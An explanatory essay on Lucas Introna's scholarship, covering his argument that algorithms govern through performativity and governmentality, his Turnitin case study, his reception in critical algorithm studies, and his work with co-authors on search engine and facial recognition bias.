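# Lucas Introna's influence on the study and governance of algorithms

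## Introna's argument about algorithms and government

Lucas Introna is a professor of organisation, technology and ethics at Lancaster University in England. He previously taught information systems at the University of Pretoria and the London School of Economics. His Lancaster staff page, *Professor Lucas Introna*, lists privacy, surveillance, plagiarism and the ethics of information technology among his subjects.

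An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a well-defined problem. Computers use algorithms to rank search results, look for fraud in card payments, match faces at airports and check student essays, and many people want these algorithms governed more closely. In *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality*, Introna (2016) first asks what an algorithm does. He argues that it acts only as part of a practice, together with people, rules and machines, and that any attempt to govern it enters the same practice and changes the people and problems there. He had presented an earlier version in May 2013 at a conference NYU Law hosted in New York.

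### What a sorting algorithm does

Introna's example is bubble sort, a method for ordering a list that most programming students learn early. Suppose a school has three exam scores, 62, 85 and 71, and gives an award to the best student. The program Introna prints puts the highest number first. Line 8 checks whether a score is smaller than the one after it. Since 62 is smaller than 85, the next few lines swap them, and the list becomes 85, 62, 71. The program then moves one place along, compares 62 with 71 and swaps those too, which gives 85, 71, 62. Once the list is in order, an administrator looks up the name beside the 85.

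Line 8 compared two numbers in order to swap them, and the program swapped them in order to sort the list and allocate the award. Line 8 could compare 62 with 85 only because earlier steps had put those values in the computer's memory. Those steps depended on a teacher who marked the papers, a clerk who typed in the marks, and somebody's decision that one exam was a fair basis for an award. In Introna's terms, each action inherits from the actions before it and imparts something to the actions after it. He compares the program to a melody, in which every note has to be right but no single note contains the tune.

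To say what is being done, an observer must therefore draw a boundary somewhere in the continuous flow of action. Introna calls this an agential cut, and it determines what counts as the actor and what counts as the act. If the boundary is drawn at line 8, the actor is a piece of code and the act is a comparison. If it includes the finished list, a program ranks students. If it extends to the administrator, a school gives an award.

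The term comes from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who explained it in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003) with an experiment on light. Light that passes through two slits forms the pattern of a wave, but the pattern disappears if the apparatus is altered to register which slit each particle goes through. Barad, following Niels Bohr, denied that light was really a wave or really a particle before anyone measured it. Each apparatus sets its own boundary between the thing measured and the measuring instrument, and light has a definite character only within that arrangement. Introna's use of the idea is looser. In the laboratory, a different cut means a different physical set-up with a different result. In his sorting example, an observer can move the boundary "more or less arbitrarily", as he says, and the list comes out the same. Moving it changes only whom the observer would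 hold to account if the award went to the wrong student.

Introna uses the term "sociomaterial assemblage" for the people, software, rules and things that together produce an action none of them produces alone. His everyday example is consent to the use of personal data, which European law requires. Users say they care about privacy but seldom read the terms, and when asked why, they often say the terms make no sense. Companies reply that the user agreed at installation. Default settings and standard contracts determine most of the decisions, and it becomes hard to say who consented to what. This is a post-humanist account of action, which treats agency as arising among people and things rather than belonging only to humans.

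The idea that matters most to Introna is performativity, the way a practice brings about the things it appears only to describe or measure. He takes it partly from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that repeated expressions of gender create it rather than reveal a hidden fact about the person. In the same way, the school creates "the best student", a particular person with a certificate, by setting an exam, ranking the scores and rewarding the top one, even though the sorted list seems only to show who the best student is.

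Introna grants that all this is also true of a hospital or an orchestra, so he has to explain why algorithms deserve special worry. Other writers had given two reasons. The first is that algorithms are inscrutable. Windows Vista apparently had fifty million lines of code, and even the designers of a machine learning system may not understand how it reaches its results. The second is that algorithms are executable, meaning that they can run in the background with nobody intervening. Introna accepts the first reason but qualifies the second, because a law must also be capable of execution to carry out the will of a legislature, and software differs only in degree. He does concede that code becomes part of daily practice more easily than ordinary language does, which makes it potentially more dangerous. But he thinks the more basic reason for concern is that algorithms help to make the categories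 and the kinds of people that they seem only to process.

### Three ways to relate algorithms and governance

Introna uses "governance" to mean order that emerges among many public and private actors when none of them can impose a solution alone. He distinguishes three ways of connecting governance with algorithms.

One approach is to govern the code. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called for "open code", whose workings are transparent at least to someone who knows the technology. Others wanted designers to build better values into software, asked Google to remove offensive suggestions from its search box, or sought tighter rules for high-frequency trading. Another approach is to govern through code, as London does when cameras read number plates and charge drivers for entering the centre. Critics of such systems object that they operate automatically and sort people in arbitrary or biased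 ways.

Introna prefers governmentality, Michel Foucault's term for governing people by shaping how they conduct themselves, through knowledge and techniques more than through commands. Foucault summarised it as "the conduct of conduct". For the practical side, Introna draws on the sociologists Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller, who argued in *Political Power beyond the State* (1992) that authorities rule largely "at a distance", through humble devices such as surveys, account books and examinations. These devices are technologies of government because they make people measurable and so governable.

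In Rose and Miller's account, governing begins by posing a problem, some respect in which reality falls short of an ideal. Experts then describe the troubled area in a form that officials can calculate with. In their example, economists had to pick out certain processes and define them as "the economy" before politicians could think of managing it. Once a method of calculation is in place in a school or a hospital, the people there work out where they stand, compare this with where they should be, and look for a way to get there. Nobody has to order them to move towards the norm, because they use their own freedom to do so.

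Introna supports transparency, but governmentality also explains his reservations about it. His earlier work with Helen Nissenbaum on search engines examined how ranking makes some websites prominent and others nearly invisible, and criticism of that kind requires some knowledge of how the ranking works. Transparency has practical limits, since companies keep valuable algorithms secret and few people could read millions of lines of code. His main reservation, which would remain even if every company published everything, is that openness leads people to focus on the code and overstate its role in what happens. The school could publish its sorting program, and any competent programmer could confirm that it sorts correctly. But reading the program would not show why one exam decides the award, or what students do differently once they know that it does.

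### Turnitin and the government of academic writing

Introna's extended example is Turnitin, a service that compares students' essays with a large store of other texts. His figures date from the mid-2010s. About 3,500 higher education institutions used the service, and they submitted 45 million texts in 2013. The company said its database held 45 billion web pages, 337 million student papers and 130 million academic articles. Introna asks how plagiarism became a problem that seemed to need this kind of solution, and says he takes no position on whether plagiarism is wrong.

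Introna begins with the word "plagiarism". Discussions of it usually go back to the Roman poet Martial, who complained that others passed off his verses as their own. Introna follows a classicist, Seo, in connecting the complaint with the book trade. There was little to steal while poems circulated as performances supported by a patron, but a poem became property once booksellers sold it. Introna sees something similar in the modern university. Fees and league tables have encouraged students to behave as customers, who trade essays for credits that lead to a degree and then a job. If an essay is a commodity, the university must make sure that the student selling it owns it. Copying then looks like fraud, though a teacher might otherwise have seen it as a clumsy stage in learning to write. This is an interpretation, and the history does not prove it. Teachers could object to copied essays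 even in a university without fees, because they cannot judge what a student has learned from someone else's words.

Ownership is hard to observe, so Turnitin measures matching text instead. It finds strings of characters in the essay that also occur in its database, and reports the share of matching text as a single percentage, the similarity index. The index is colour-coded: blue for no match, green for one matching word to 24 percent, yellow for 25 to 49, orange for 50 to 74, and red for 75 and above. Turnitin still lists the same bands in its guide for what it calls classic assignments. The index does not distinguish properly marked quotations from plagiarised text.

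Turnitin also doesn't catch all copying. Its algorithm is proprietary, so Introna studied published ones, including one called winnowing, and ran preliminary experiments on how Turnitin itself seems to behave. A program of this type first strips out spaces and formatting, leaving one long string of characters. It converts each short run of characters into a number, using a function that always gives the same number for the same run. It then keeps a sample of the numbers, with at least one from every stretch of a certain length, and stores the sample as the document's fingerprint, which can be as small as 0.54 percent of the original. Documents whose fingerprints have numbers in common probably share text.

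A student who copies a passage and leaves long runs of it intact will produce a match. Changing every fourth word, an example from Lancaster University's *Addressing the Inherent Biases in Automated Systems*, leaves no run of more than three words, so the student may escape detection even though three quarters of the words and all the ideas are someone else's. A small change in the right place can also hide a passage when heavier editing elsewhere fails to. Native speakers often have the vocabulary and grammar to rewrite this way, but people writing in a second language and beginners struggling with the jargon of a discipline tend to keep larger pieces of their sources. Introna concludes that the software often detects the difference between skilful and unskilful copiers.

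Plagiarism detection software harms non-native writers in two ways. It is more likely to catch those who cheat than fluent classmates who cheat as much, and it may also flag those who don't mean to cheat but build their own argument from borrowed phrases because they lack better ones. Introna had worked on this problem for years with his Lancaster colleague Niall Hayes, in a project that included fieldwork in Greece, India and China. Hayes and Introna (2005) warned in *Systems for the production of plagiarists?* that badly framed use of detection systems in British universities could unintentionally turn international students into "plagiarists". Introna and Hayes (2011) drew on a long case study of teaching and assessment in Greek public universities to argue in *On sociomaterial imbrications* that detection makes plagiarists of some students who are not and clears others who are.

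The size of the bias is unclear. The 2016 article says only that non-native speakers could be detected disproportionately. Lancaster University, which had an incentive to make the research look impressive, states the disproportion as a finding in its account of the research's impact. Neither source gives detection rates for native and non-native writers who copied the same amount. The bias can reasonably be inferred from how matching works, but measuring its size would require a separate test.

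Someone also has to interpret the percentage. Introna quotes a professor of political science who, in 2008, preferred scores between 20 and 35 percent, which spans the green and yellow bands. He thought such a score suggested a solid research paper, because footnotes and bibliographies raise it, and that a very low score suggested a paper with few references. The highest score he had seen was 85 percent, from a student who had faithfully footnoted pages of copied text. He attributed this to the student not knowing how to use sources. He let students see their own reports and called them "partners in policing their own work".

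The students were less sure what the number meant. One, whose draft about the civil rights movement scored 57 percent, asked an online forum whether this meant trouble. Another blamed a high score on the reference list and cover page, and wondered whether the panic was over nothing. These posts fit Rose and Miller's description fairly well, because the students were trying to calibrate themselves, though nobody had told them what their scores should be.

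Introna argues that teachers change as well. Advisers urge them to redesign assignments that invite copying, which makes teachers part of the problem to be corrected too. Many teachers say that, to be fair, they must submit every essay, because they would miss the skilful copiers. Introna takes this as a sign that they trust the algorithm's objectivity over their own judgement. He adds that disciplinary hearings treat the report as definitive. Some universities advise otherwise. Leeds Beckett University, for example, tells students in *How do I interpret a Turnitin Similarity Report?* that some matching is natural, and that the lecturer uses the score to investigate whether a match is acceptable.

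The last step in the case is self-government. Some universities let students run an essay through the software and correct it before submission. Students elsewhere could use WriteCheck, which Turnitin sold at $7.95 a paper. In a testimonial on its website, one customer welcomed the chance to catch missed citations. Introna reads this as students internalizing the measurement, so that they come to see good writing as text that the software cannot match, and themselves as owners of original texts rather than learners of a subject.

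Here the argument goes well beyond its evidence. Introna shows how published matching algorithms work, that a market for self-checking existed, and that some students worried about their scores. But he has no systematic sample of students, and he infers how they came to see themselves from forum posts, teachers' remarks and a testimonial that the seller had picked. Someone who pays $7.95 may only want to avoid a penalty, without seeing themselves any differently. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to interview students over time, preferably at universities with the software and without it. The claim is also hard to refute as it stands, because Introna counts opposite responses as effects of the governing practice. Students at the University of California, Davis, handed their peers cards and pencils with slogans about honesty, while students elsewhere looked for ways to beat the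 system.

He concludes from the case that measures used to govern become part of the flow they are meant to control, have effects that nobody planned, and may themselves need governing. His sharpest example is ghostwriting. If essays are commodities and a clean report is the test of honesty, a rational customer can buy an essay, and a website he cites charged $300 for ten undergraduate pages delivered within three days. An essay written to order should match little or nothing in the database, so Introna suggests that detection may reproduce the conduct it was meant to stop. But his notes mention a political science journal that was discussing students' use of ghostwriters in 1973, more than twenty years before Turnitin began. The software therefore cannot have created that trade. It may have led more students to use ghostwriters, but the article has no figures to show whether it did.

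## How critical algorithm studies took up his work

Critical algorithm studies is research in the social sciences, humanities and law that treats algorithms as social and political matters. Introna published in two journal issues that brought together early work in the field, and he spoke at a conference held between them. Yet the evidence up to 2016 suggests that researchers in the field knew him mainly as a critic of biased software, and less for his argument about how algorithms govern people.

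### Two journal issues and a conference

In 2011 *Theory, Culture & Society* published an issue with several articles on computer code. Adrian Mackenzie and Theo Vurdubakis opened it with an essay on code, performativity and crisis. Introna's "The Enframing of Code" dealt with agency, originality and the plagiarist, themes he returned to in his study of Turnitin. Marc Lenglet wrote about trading algorithms and financial regulation. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, wrote "Data Derivatives", about security risk. Her article is also listed in *Algorithms and architecture*, a bibliography from the University of California Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI). Sharing an issue is weak evidence of influence, since contributors often write without seeing each other's articles.

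The "Governing Algorithms" conference at New York University, on 16 and 17 May 2013, is better evidence, because Introna spoke there to people who went on to shape the field. In his announcement of the conference, Malte Ziewitz (2013) lists the organisers as Solon Barocas, Sophie Hood, Helen Nissenbaum and himself. Nissenbaum had already written three papers with Introna, which may be why he was on the programme.

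The organisers asked the main speakers on the second day to respond in writing to *Governing Algorithms*, a twelve-page paper by Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013). In it, they described algorithms as a modern myth and asked, "What exactly is it that algorithms 'do'?" Introna took up the question almost word for word, and his 2016 article has a section on "the doing of algorithms". He also cites the paper when he introduces the reasons people give for fearing algorithms.

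Introna's talk was titled "Algorithms, Performativity and Governability", according to the programme preserved in Platformed's *Governing Algorithms* (2013). Lisa Gitelman, a professor of English and media at NYU, and Matthew Jones, a historian of science at Columbia, responded to him. According to NYU Law's report, he separated the code of an algorithm from its "doing" and spoke of actors in a "dance of agency". The report mentions neither Foucault nor plagiarism software, though the published article has governmentality in its title and Turnitin as its main case. Introna thanked the participants for comments that helped the article, so the discussion may have pushed him towards Foucault. But the report covers his talk in only two sentences and could easily have left out any mention he made of Foucault.

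Moritz Hardt, then a computer scientist at IBM, spoke at the conference about how designers might account for fairness. In *Occupy algorithms* (2013), he recalled meeting anthropologists, historians, economists, financial analysts, lawyers and philosophers there, and found the range new and challenging. Francesca Musiani drew on the conference for *Governance by algorithms* (2013), where she asks what algorithms do, using search queries and shopping recommendations as examples. The question therefore spread quickly, although Musiani could have taken it from the organisers as easily as from Introna.

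A 2016 issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values* collected several of the papers. Introna's article on governmentality follows the introduction. Daniel Neyland, another main speaker, contributed an article on an ethical algorithmic system, as did two of the discussants, Mike Ananny and Tal Zarsky, on other subjects. The other two main speakers, Tarleton Gillespie and Frank Pasquale, published elsewhere. Gillespie's essay "The Relevance of Algorithms" appeared in a 2014 collection on media technologies, and Pasquale's paper on finance was related to his 2015 book *The Black Box Society*.

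Ziewitz's introduction, *Governing Algorithms* (2016), gives an early sign of how colleagues used Introna's work. It cites Introna's paper with Nissenbaum on bias and his paper with David Wood on surveillance. Both papers were more than ten years old by then.

### How a reading list classified him

Gillespie and the anthropologist Nick Seaver compiled the Social Media Collective's *"Critical algorithm studies" reading list* (2015). It contained 132 citations when it first appeared on 5 November 2015, and they called it an unfinished document. They added many more citations over the next year, often at readers' suggestion.

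In the version of 15 December 2016, Gillespie and Seaver, in *Critical algorithm studies*, include exactly six works by Introna. Gillespie himself has five, Rob Kitchin and Antoinette Rouvroy have two each, and Amoore has one. Five of Introna's six come under the heading for embedded values and bias:

- two papers on search engines with Nissenbaum, both from 2000
- the 2004 paper on facial recognition with Wood
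- a 2009 report on facial recognition with Nissenbaum
- "The Enframing of Code", from 2011

Gillespie and Seaver list the governmentality article under a different heading, for work on rationalisation, automation and the loss of human judgement. None of the six is among the 17 works they list under "complex technical assemblages", which include Amoore's "Algorithmic War" and an article by Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns.

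The bias heading has 43 entries in order of date, and Introna, Nissenbaum or both wrote seven of the first ten. That makes Introna one of the earliest authors in this part of the field. Gillespie and Seaver link the group to research on values in design. They think it raises questions about whether designers knew about a bias, how it got into the system, who feels the effects and whether those people can see it. The papers on search and facial recognition fit this description well.

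The two later articles fit their groups less well. Gillespie and Seaver describe the assemblages group as "actor network -ish", after actor-network theory, an approach associated with Bruno Latour that explains an action by following the people and things involved in it. Introna's 2016 article would have suited that group, since it cites six works by Latour, one of them written with Steve Woolgar, and treats an algorithm as one part of a sociomaterial assemblage. Gillespie and Seaver put it elsewhere, which suggests that they read it more as a warning about measurement than as a theory of action.

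This is a modest inference from two people's quick judgement. They called their categories provisional, and they added Amoore's article only after a reader suggested it in the comments. Rouvroy and Berns's article also has governmentality in its title, yet they put it in the assemblages group. The list also omits Introna's chapter in *Algorithmic Cultures*, a collection edited by Robert Seyfert and Jonathan Roberge, though it includes Gillespie's chapter from the same book.

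Still, a reading group that worked from the list, described in @algorithm_club's *Twitter book club on the theme of critical algorithm studies*, chose "Shaping the Web" for its session on 18 December 2015. Like the work Ziewitz chose, this search engine paper is one of the older ones Introna wrote with a co-author.

### Who cites whom

Introna's 2016 article does not cite Kitchin, Gillespie, Rouvroy or Amoore, the four writers whose ideas most resemble his. Kitchin's best-known article on algorithms came out later, but relevant work by the other three was already in print. Introna builds instead on Latour, Barad, and Rose and Miller.

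The resemblance is closest in the work of Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland. In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2017), he calls algorithms "performative in nature" and argues that they work only as part of wider socio-technical assemblages. He warns that a researcher who studies code alone risks making a fetish of it. Kitchin does not cite Introna, although he submitted his article at the end of September 2015, almost four months after Introna's had appeared online.

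Kitchin does cite several writers whose work was close to Introna's. For the claim that algorithms are performative, he cites Mackenzie and Vurdubakis, whose essay opened the 2011 issue that also carried Introna's article. He also cites Lenglet from that issue, and the organisers' paper and Pasquale's draft from the New York conference. Kitchin and Introna share older sources too. Both use Robert Kowalski's definition of an algorithm as logic plus control, cite Ellen Ullman's book about her life as a programmer, and draw on Wendy Chun's criticism of the way people treat code. These common sources are enough to explain the resemblance.

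Gillespie knew of six of Introna's works by the end of 2016 at the latest, because he helped to put them on a reading list. He also presented at the same conference as Introna, but neither fact establishes that he borrowed the argument about self-government.

A citation count would not show whether later authors used Introna's account of governing. That requires reading the passage where each citation occurs. A count would give Ziewitz's reference to a paper on search engine bias the same weight as a study built on the governmentality argument. It would also combine the articles Introna wrote alone with those he wrote with Nissenbaum or Wood, and miss anything that listeners took from his 2013 talk.

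### How an algorithm governs a person

These writers differ most clearly on how an algorithm governs a person. The self-government Introna describes happens only if the person knows about the measure and adopts it as a standard.

Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, and Berns use the term algorithmic governmentality for government through data profiles and predictions. Organisations first collect traces of behaviour in bulk, such as clicks, purchases and movements. Software then searches the traces for correlations and builds profiles from them. Finally, the organisations use the profiles to anticipate what people will do, and adjust what those people see or are allowed to do. Each trace is only a fragment of someone's life, and each profile covers many people at once. The process works without anyone having to think about a norm and decide whether to meet it. This is why Rouvroy and Berns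 hold that profiling largely bypasses the reflective subject, the person who considers reasons and could object.

Suppose a university found that students who log in only late at night and open few of the set readings are more likely to buy essays. It could quietly require an oral examination from every student who fits that pattern. Unlike students who see a Turnitin score and can edit their text to lower it, these students would have no score to change and might never learn that a profile existed.

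One university could govern its students in both ways. If students learned that late log-ins attracted attention, some would start to log in at noon, and Rouvroy's kind of government would turn into Introna's. The two accounts therefore compete less than they appear to. Introna's works best where people can see a measure and change their result, as with essay scores, credit scores and search rankings, while Rouvroy's works best where they can't. Neither writer gives a good reason to think that all algorithms govern in the same way.

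Amoore is closer to Rouvroy. Her 2011 article on data derivatives concerns security systems that piece together fragments of data to infer who a traveller might turn out to be, regardless of what that traveller thinks or intends. In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) argued that machine learning algorithms learn through their relations with human practices and are more than their source code. She concludes that examining the code cannot explain how they affect people, and that nobody can simply write ethics into them. Introna shares this reservation about code, but he concentrates on what a measure does to the people who try to meet it, while Amoore is also concerned with how data about some people help to decide what happens to others.

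Gillespie writes about what he calls public relevance algorithms, which select the information people see on search engines and social media. He argues that users reshape their habits to suit these systems, for example by adding a hashtag to make a post easier to find. This is close to Introna's view, because the users know roughly what the system rewards and adapt to it. But Gillespie worries mostly about public knowledge, including the picture of itself that the public gets from a list of trending topics, while Introna worries about the kind of person someone becomes by adapting.

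Kitchin allows for both persuasion and force, writing that organisations use algorithms to "seduce, coerce, discipline, regulate and control". He and his colleague Martin Dodge coined the term "automated management" for decisions that software makes without human oversight. Such software can issue a fine or refuse a loan whether or not the person has internalised any standard. But Kitchin also quotes the media theorist Alexander Galloway on how players of a game learn and internalise its algorithm, and he points out that users resist, as when website owners try to trick Google's ranking.

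Kitchin contributes mainly to method. He compares six ways to study algorithms, including reading the source code, testing a closed system with dummy data, interviewing its designers and observing the people who use it. Each has a weakness. Someone who reads the code must be both a programmer and an expert in the field where the code is used, and may still learn little about its effects. Tests with dummy data give only a rough idea of how a system works. Kitchin therefore recommends combining methods, and he warns against generalising from a single encounter with an algorithm, because the same one can behave differently with other users or in another place. The warning also applies to Introna, who relies on one extended case.

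## Search engines and facial recognition in surveillance studies and AI ethics

Introna's reputation as a critic of biased software comes from papers about search engines and facial recognition that he published between 2000 and 2009, mostly with co-authors. These papers are more concrete than his later work on governmentality. He and his colleagues examined each system step by step, looked for choices that favoured some people over others, and asked whether the people who lost out could have known about those choices.

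### Which websites people find

A search engine can return only pages already in its index, so people cannot use it to find a site it has missed. It also ranks the pages that match a query, and few people read far down the list, so an indexed site may still go unseen. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and give prominence to others. They thought this conflicted with the ideals that had won the web so much support.

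Laura Granka, who reviewed their argument ten years later in *The Politics of Search* (2010), explains how search engines rank pages. An engine counts how often the words of a query appear on a page, adjusting for the page's length and how common the words are elsewhere. It also uses the page's title and the words other sites use to link to it. Links to a page raise its ranking, especially links from sites with many links of their own. The engine also records which results people click and how long they stay.

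Introna and Nissenbaum worried that popular sites tend to stay popular. Suppose a small patients' group publishes a good page about diabetes. It may match a query as well as a famous hospital's page does, but the hospital's page appears higher because it has thousands of links. More people then click on the hospital's page, and those clicks can keep it there, even though nobody at the search company has decided against the patients' group.

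Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would correct the problem, even though people who get poor results can switch engines. They expected searchers to click on the first useful result and stop, whereas a market needs customers who have a real choice of suppliers and compare what they offer. They also predicted that engines competing for users would pander to mass tastes. They therefore proposed public oversight of search engines and disclosure of how the engines index and rank pages, so that searchers would understand why they saw certain results and site owners would know how to be found.

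### Google's researcher replies

When Granka wrote her review, she was at Stanford University and also worked in user experience research at Google. She credited Introna and Nissenbaum as among the first to identify the problems of leaving search to the market. By 2010 search had developed largely without either of their remedies, and she thought it had turned out better than they feared.

She objected to full transparency. Textbooks already explained the general principles of ranking, and the companies kept only the exact weights secret. Publishing the weights would help spammers more than ordinary searchers, few of whom would study them. It would also let every engine copy the best formula, so a site ranked low on one engine would rank low on all of them. But she saw a use for partial disclosure, or regulation, to stop a company from slipping paid results into its ordinary ranking.

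Granka also thought that the picture of the passive searcher was outdated. In experiments she cited, when researchers secretly reversed the order of the first ten results, participants spent longer on the page, clicked further down, and reworded their query more often. A survey found that more than 60 percent of searchers used more than one engine. She admitted that the cost of computers and servers made it hard for new companies to enter the market.

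This evidence answers only part of the original worry. The experiments show that people notice a change as crude as reversing the order of the results, but not that they would notice if a relevant site fell from fifth place to fifteenth or disappeared. Searchers can complain about bad results, but they can't notice that a site is missing if they have never heard of it. Competition therefore puts more pressure on search engines to satisfy their users than to treat the sites they rank fairly.

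Granka also argued that the concentration of web traffic on a few sites, which critics had pointed out, mainly reflects what most people want. She suggested measuring exclusion by examining each query as a separate market, an idea that Introna and Nissenbaum had mentioned briefly. A researcher could check who owns the top ten or twenty results for "diabetes", and whether the eleventh result adds any information to the first ten. This is a better test of exclusion than total traffic, but she knew of no study that had done this, so the test could not yet count in favour of search engines.

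Spammers who adjust their pages to suit a ranking resemble the students in Introna's Turnitin case. Granka treats such adjustment as a reason for secrecy, while Introna treats it as part of how algorithms govern.

Granka names about a dozen later works that extended the arguments of "Shaping the Web", including one by Frank Pasquale, who later spoke at the same New York conference as Introna. Her own article is stronger evidence of influence than that list, because she spends eleven pages critiquing the paper's argument. *Does Google shape what we know?*, a section of a UCL Press book, calls the argument influential but maintains that search engines only channel attention and that users determine the outcome.

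### How a face becomes a match

Surveillance studies examines how people are watched, recorded and sorted, and with what effects. Introna contributed to the field with *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (2004), an article on facial recognition in public cameras that he wrote with David Wood, an urban researcher at the University of Newcastle. The article appeared in a special issue of *Surveillance & Society* that Wood co-edited. The article's main ideas came partly from earlier work in the field. Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong had coined the term "algorithmic surveillance" in 1999, and Wood had already written with Stephen Graham about how digital technology changes surveillance.

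Facial recognition starts with a photograph, perhaps from an airport camera. Software finds the face, adjusts the image to a standard form, and reduces it to a set of numbers called a template. Templates in FaceIt, a commercial system of the time, could be as small as 84 bytes, about the size of a line of text. Some algorithms recorded how a face differed from a standard face built from a collection of photographs. Others measured distances and angles between points such as the eyes and the nose. The software then compares the new template with those in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, an alarm alerts an operator to look.

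A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, and a high threshold does the opposite. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the photographs used to build the standard face, the features to keep, and the people who go into the database. The traveller sees none of these choices and may not know that the camera recognises faces.

Introna and Wood called facial recognition a "silent" technology because it fits inside existing cameras, needs no participation from the people it films, and is easy for its owner to repurpose. The code is usually proprietary, and only a handful of experts can interpret the statistics. Introna and Wood contrasted it with a motorway, which most societies build only after consultation and impact studies, whereas facial recognition was added to shopping centre cameras without either.

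### The evidence in 2004

Introna and Wood could not inspect the code, so they relied on published tests. The largest was the Facial Recognition Vendor Test of 2002, in which systems from ten companies searched for faces among 37,437 people who had applied for visas in Mexico. The best system ranked the right person first 73 percent of the time, but only about half the time with outdoor photographs. The top systems' identification rates were six to nine percentage points higher for men than for women. On average, these systems identified 62 percent of people aged 18 to 22 and 74 percent of those aged 38 to 42. Modern systems are far more accurate.

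The visa photographs could not show differences by race, so Introna and Wood turned to a 2003 study by Geof Givens and colleagues, which found that the software recognised Asian and African-American faces more easily than white ones. Introna and Wood saw this as a disadvantage for Asian and African-American people. If operators raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, they argued, these groups would set off more of the remaining alarms, including the mistaken ones. Guards might then take an alarm especially seriously because they knew the system was on a strict setting.

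This reasoning has a gap. A system can fail to link two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or link photographs of two different people (a false positive). Givens's result concerned how often the software found people who were in the database, not how often it mistook one person for another. If minority faces were easy to recognise because they were distinctive, as Introna and Wood supposed, the software should have confused them with other people less often.

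Their conclusion could still hold for another reason, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone. If it tends to give one group higher similarity scores, more members of that group will pass the threshold, both when they should and when they shouldn't. The 2004 evidence could not show whether this was happening.

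Introna and Wood's one real case comes from the airport in Fresno, California, where a system produced about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. Shortly after it was installed, the system flagged a man who, according to a magazine report they quote, looked as if he might be from the Middle East. The FBI detained him, and he caught his flight the next day. Introna and Wood thought this clearly demonstrated their argument. The case shows that officials may act on a false alarm, and perhaps on a man's appearance, but without knowing whom else the system flagged, nobody can tell whether the system was biased against him.

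### Disclosive ethics

Introna and Wood asked for more research on bias and on systems in use. They also wanted laws against misuse, particularly by private owners, and strict control over the circulation of people's facial templates. In *Disclosive ethics and information technology*, Introna (2005) then turned the case into a general method, disclosive ethics, which shows the value choices closed off inside a technology's design so that people can contest them. He followed suggestions by the philosopher Philip Brey but applied them differently.

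Introna describes design as a process of closure. An engineer picks a set of photographs to build the standard face, and that choice becomes a hidden part of a product. An airport buys the product and connects it to a watch list, and guards learn a procedure for responding to alarms. By then, few people know there was a choice, and changing it would disrupt everything that depends on it. The analyst examines the technical details and the practices around them to make the choice visible again. Introna's account also includes closures that nobody planned.

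In *Ethical aspects of face recognition systems in public places* (2004), Brey considers error, privacy and "function creep", the spread of a system to new uses, and asks whether these problems outweigh the gain in security. Introna and Wood were more sceptical about privacy as the main complaint, which they thought fitted automated systems less and less well. Their concern about bias adds that the burden of errors may fall mostly on certain groups, which a general complaint about privacy leaves out.

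The most practical work in this strand is *Facial Recognition Technology. A Survey of Policy and Implementation Issues* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2009), a 60-page report for a New York University centre on catastrophe preparedness. Introna and Nissenbaum set out to connect the technical research with the social-scientific criticism. Without rejecting facial recognition outright, they distinguished between tasks for which the technology seemed ready, tasks where better software or sound procedures might help, and problems that looked intractable.

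### Error rates now

Since then NIST has measured the two kinds of error separately. Its 2019 study found that most algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that false negatives depend heavily on photo quality, and that poor lighting can make them more common among people with dark skin. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

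NIST's explanation of its database-search results, updated on 22 December 2025, gives an example in which false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. For West African women, they were about 19 times as common. Elsewhere in the same results, the false-positive rate was no more than three times that for East European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

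NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases, because a group with more people in the database has more chances for a false match. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, equal numbers of women from each region would reduce the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raise the ratio of 19 to about 50. This rough calculation suggests that the uneven group sizes account for much of the first gap, though a large one remains, and make the second look smaller.

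The 2002 test had already reported differences by age and sex, and Introna and Wood took their figures from it, so Introna should not be credited with this programme of measurement. Granka's detailed reply to the search paper is stronger evidence of use than Ziewitz's citation and the reading list are for the facial recognition papers.

### Design and what people do with it

In 2004 Introna and Wood wrote that technology "by its very design, includes certain interests and excludes others". Their example was a cash machine, designed for customers who can see the screen and remember a number. In their view the bias began in the machine and other practices multiplied it, and they already recognised that the exclusion becomes more serious when banks close their branches. Brigham and Introna, in *Invoking politics and ethics in the design of information technology*, later asked whether attention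 to particular systems misses how technology shapes people's capacity to act. By 2016 Introna treated code as only one part of an action and gave it no special status as the source of the politics.

The change affects what counts as a remedy. Engineers can fix a design problem by testing the system and replacing the faulty part, but if the problem lies in the whole practice, a better algorithm may leave much of it in place.

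A recent British case supports both views. Police forces use facial recognition software to compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software and found large differences between demographic groups in a limited set of circumstances. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly return a match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives this rate as 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for black people. Among black people, it was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women.

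The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, tried to fix the bias through design, buying a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that the bias had been known for over a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure to address it, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

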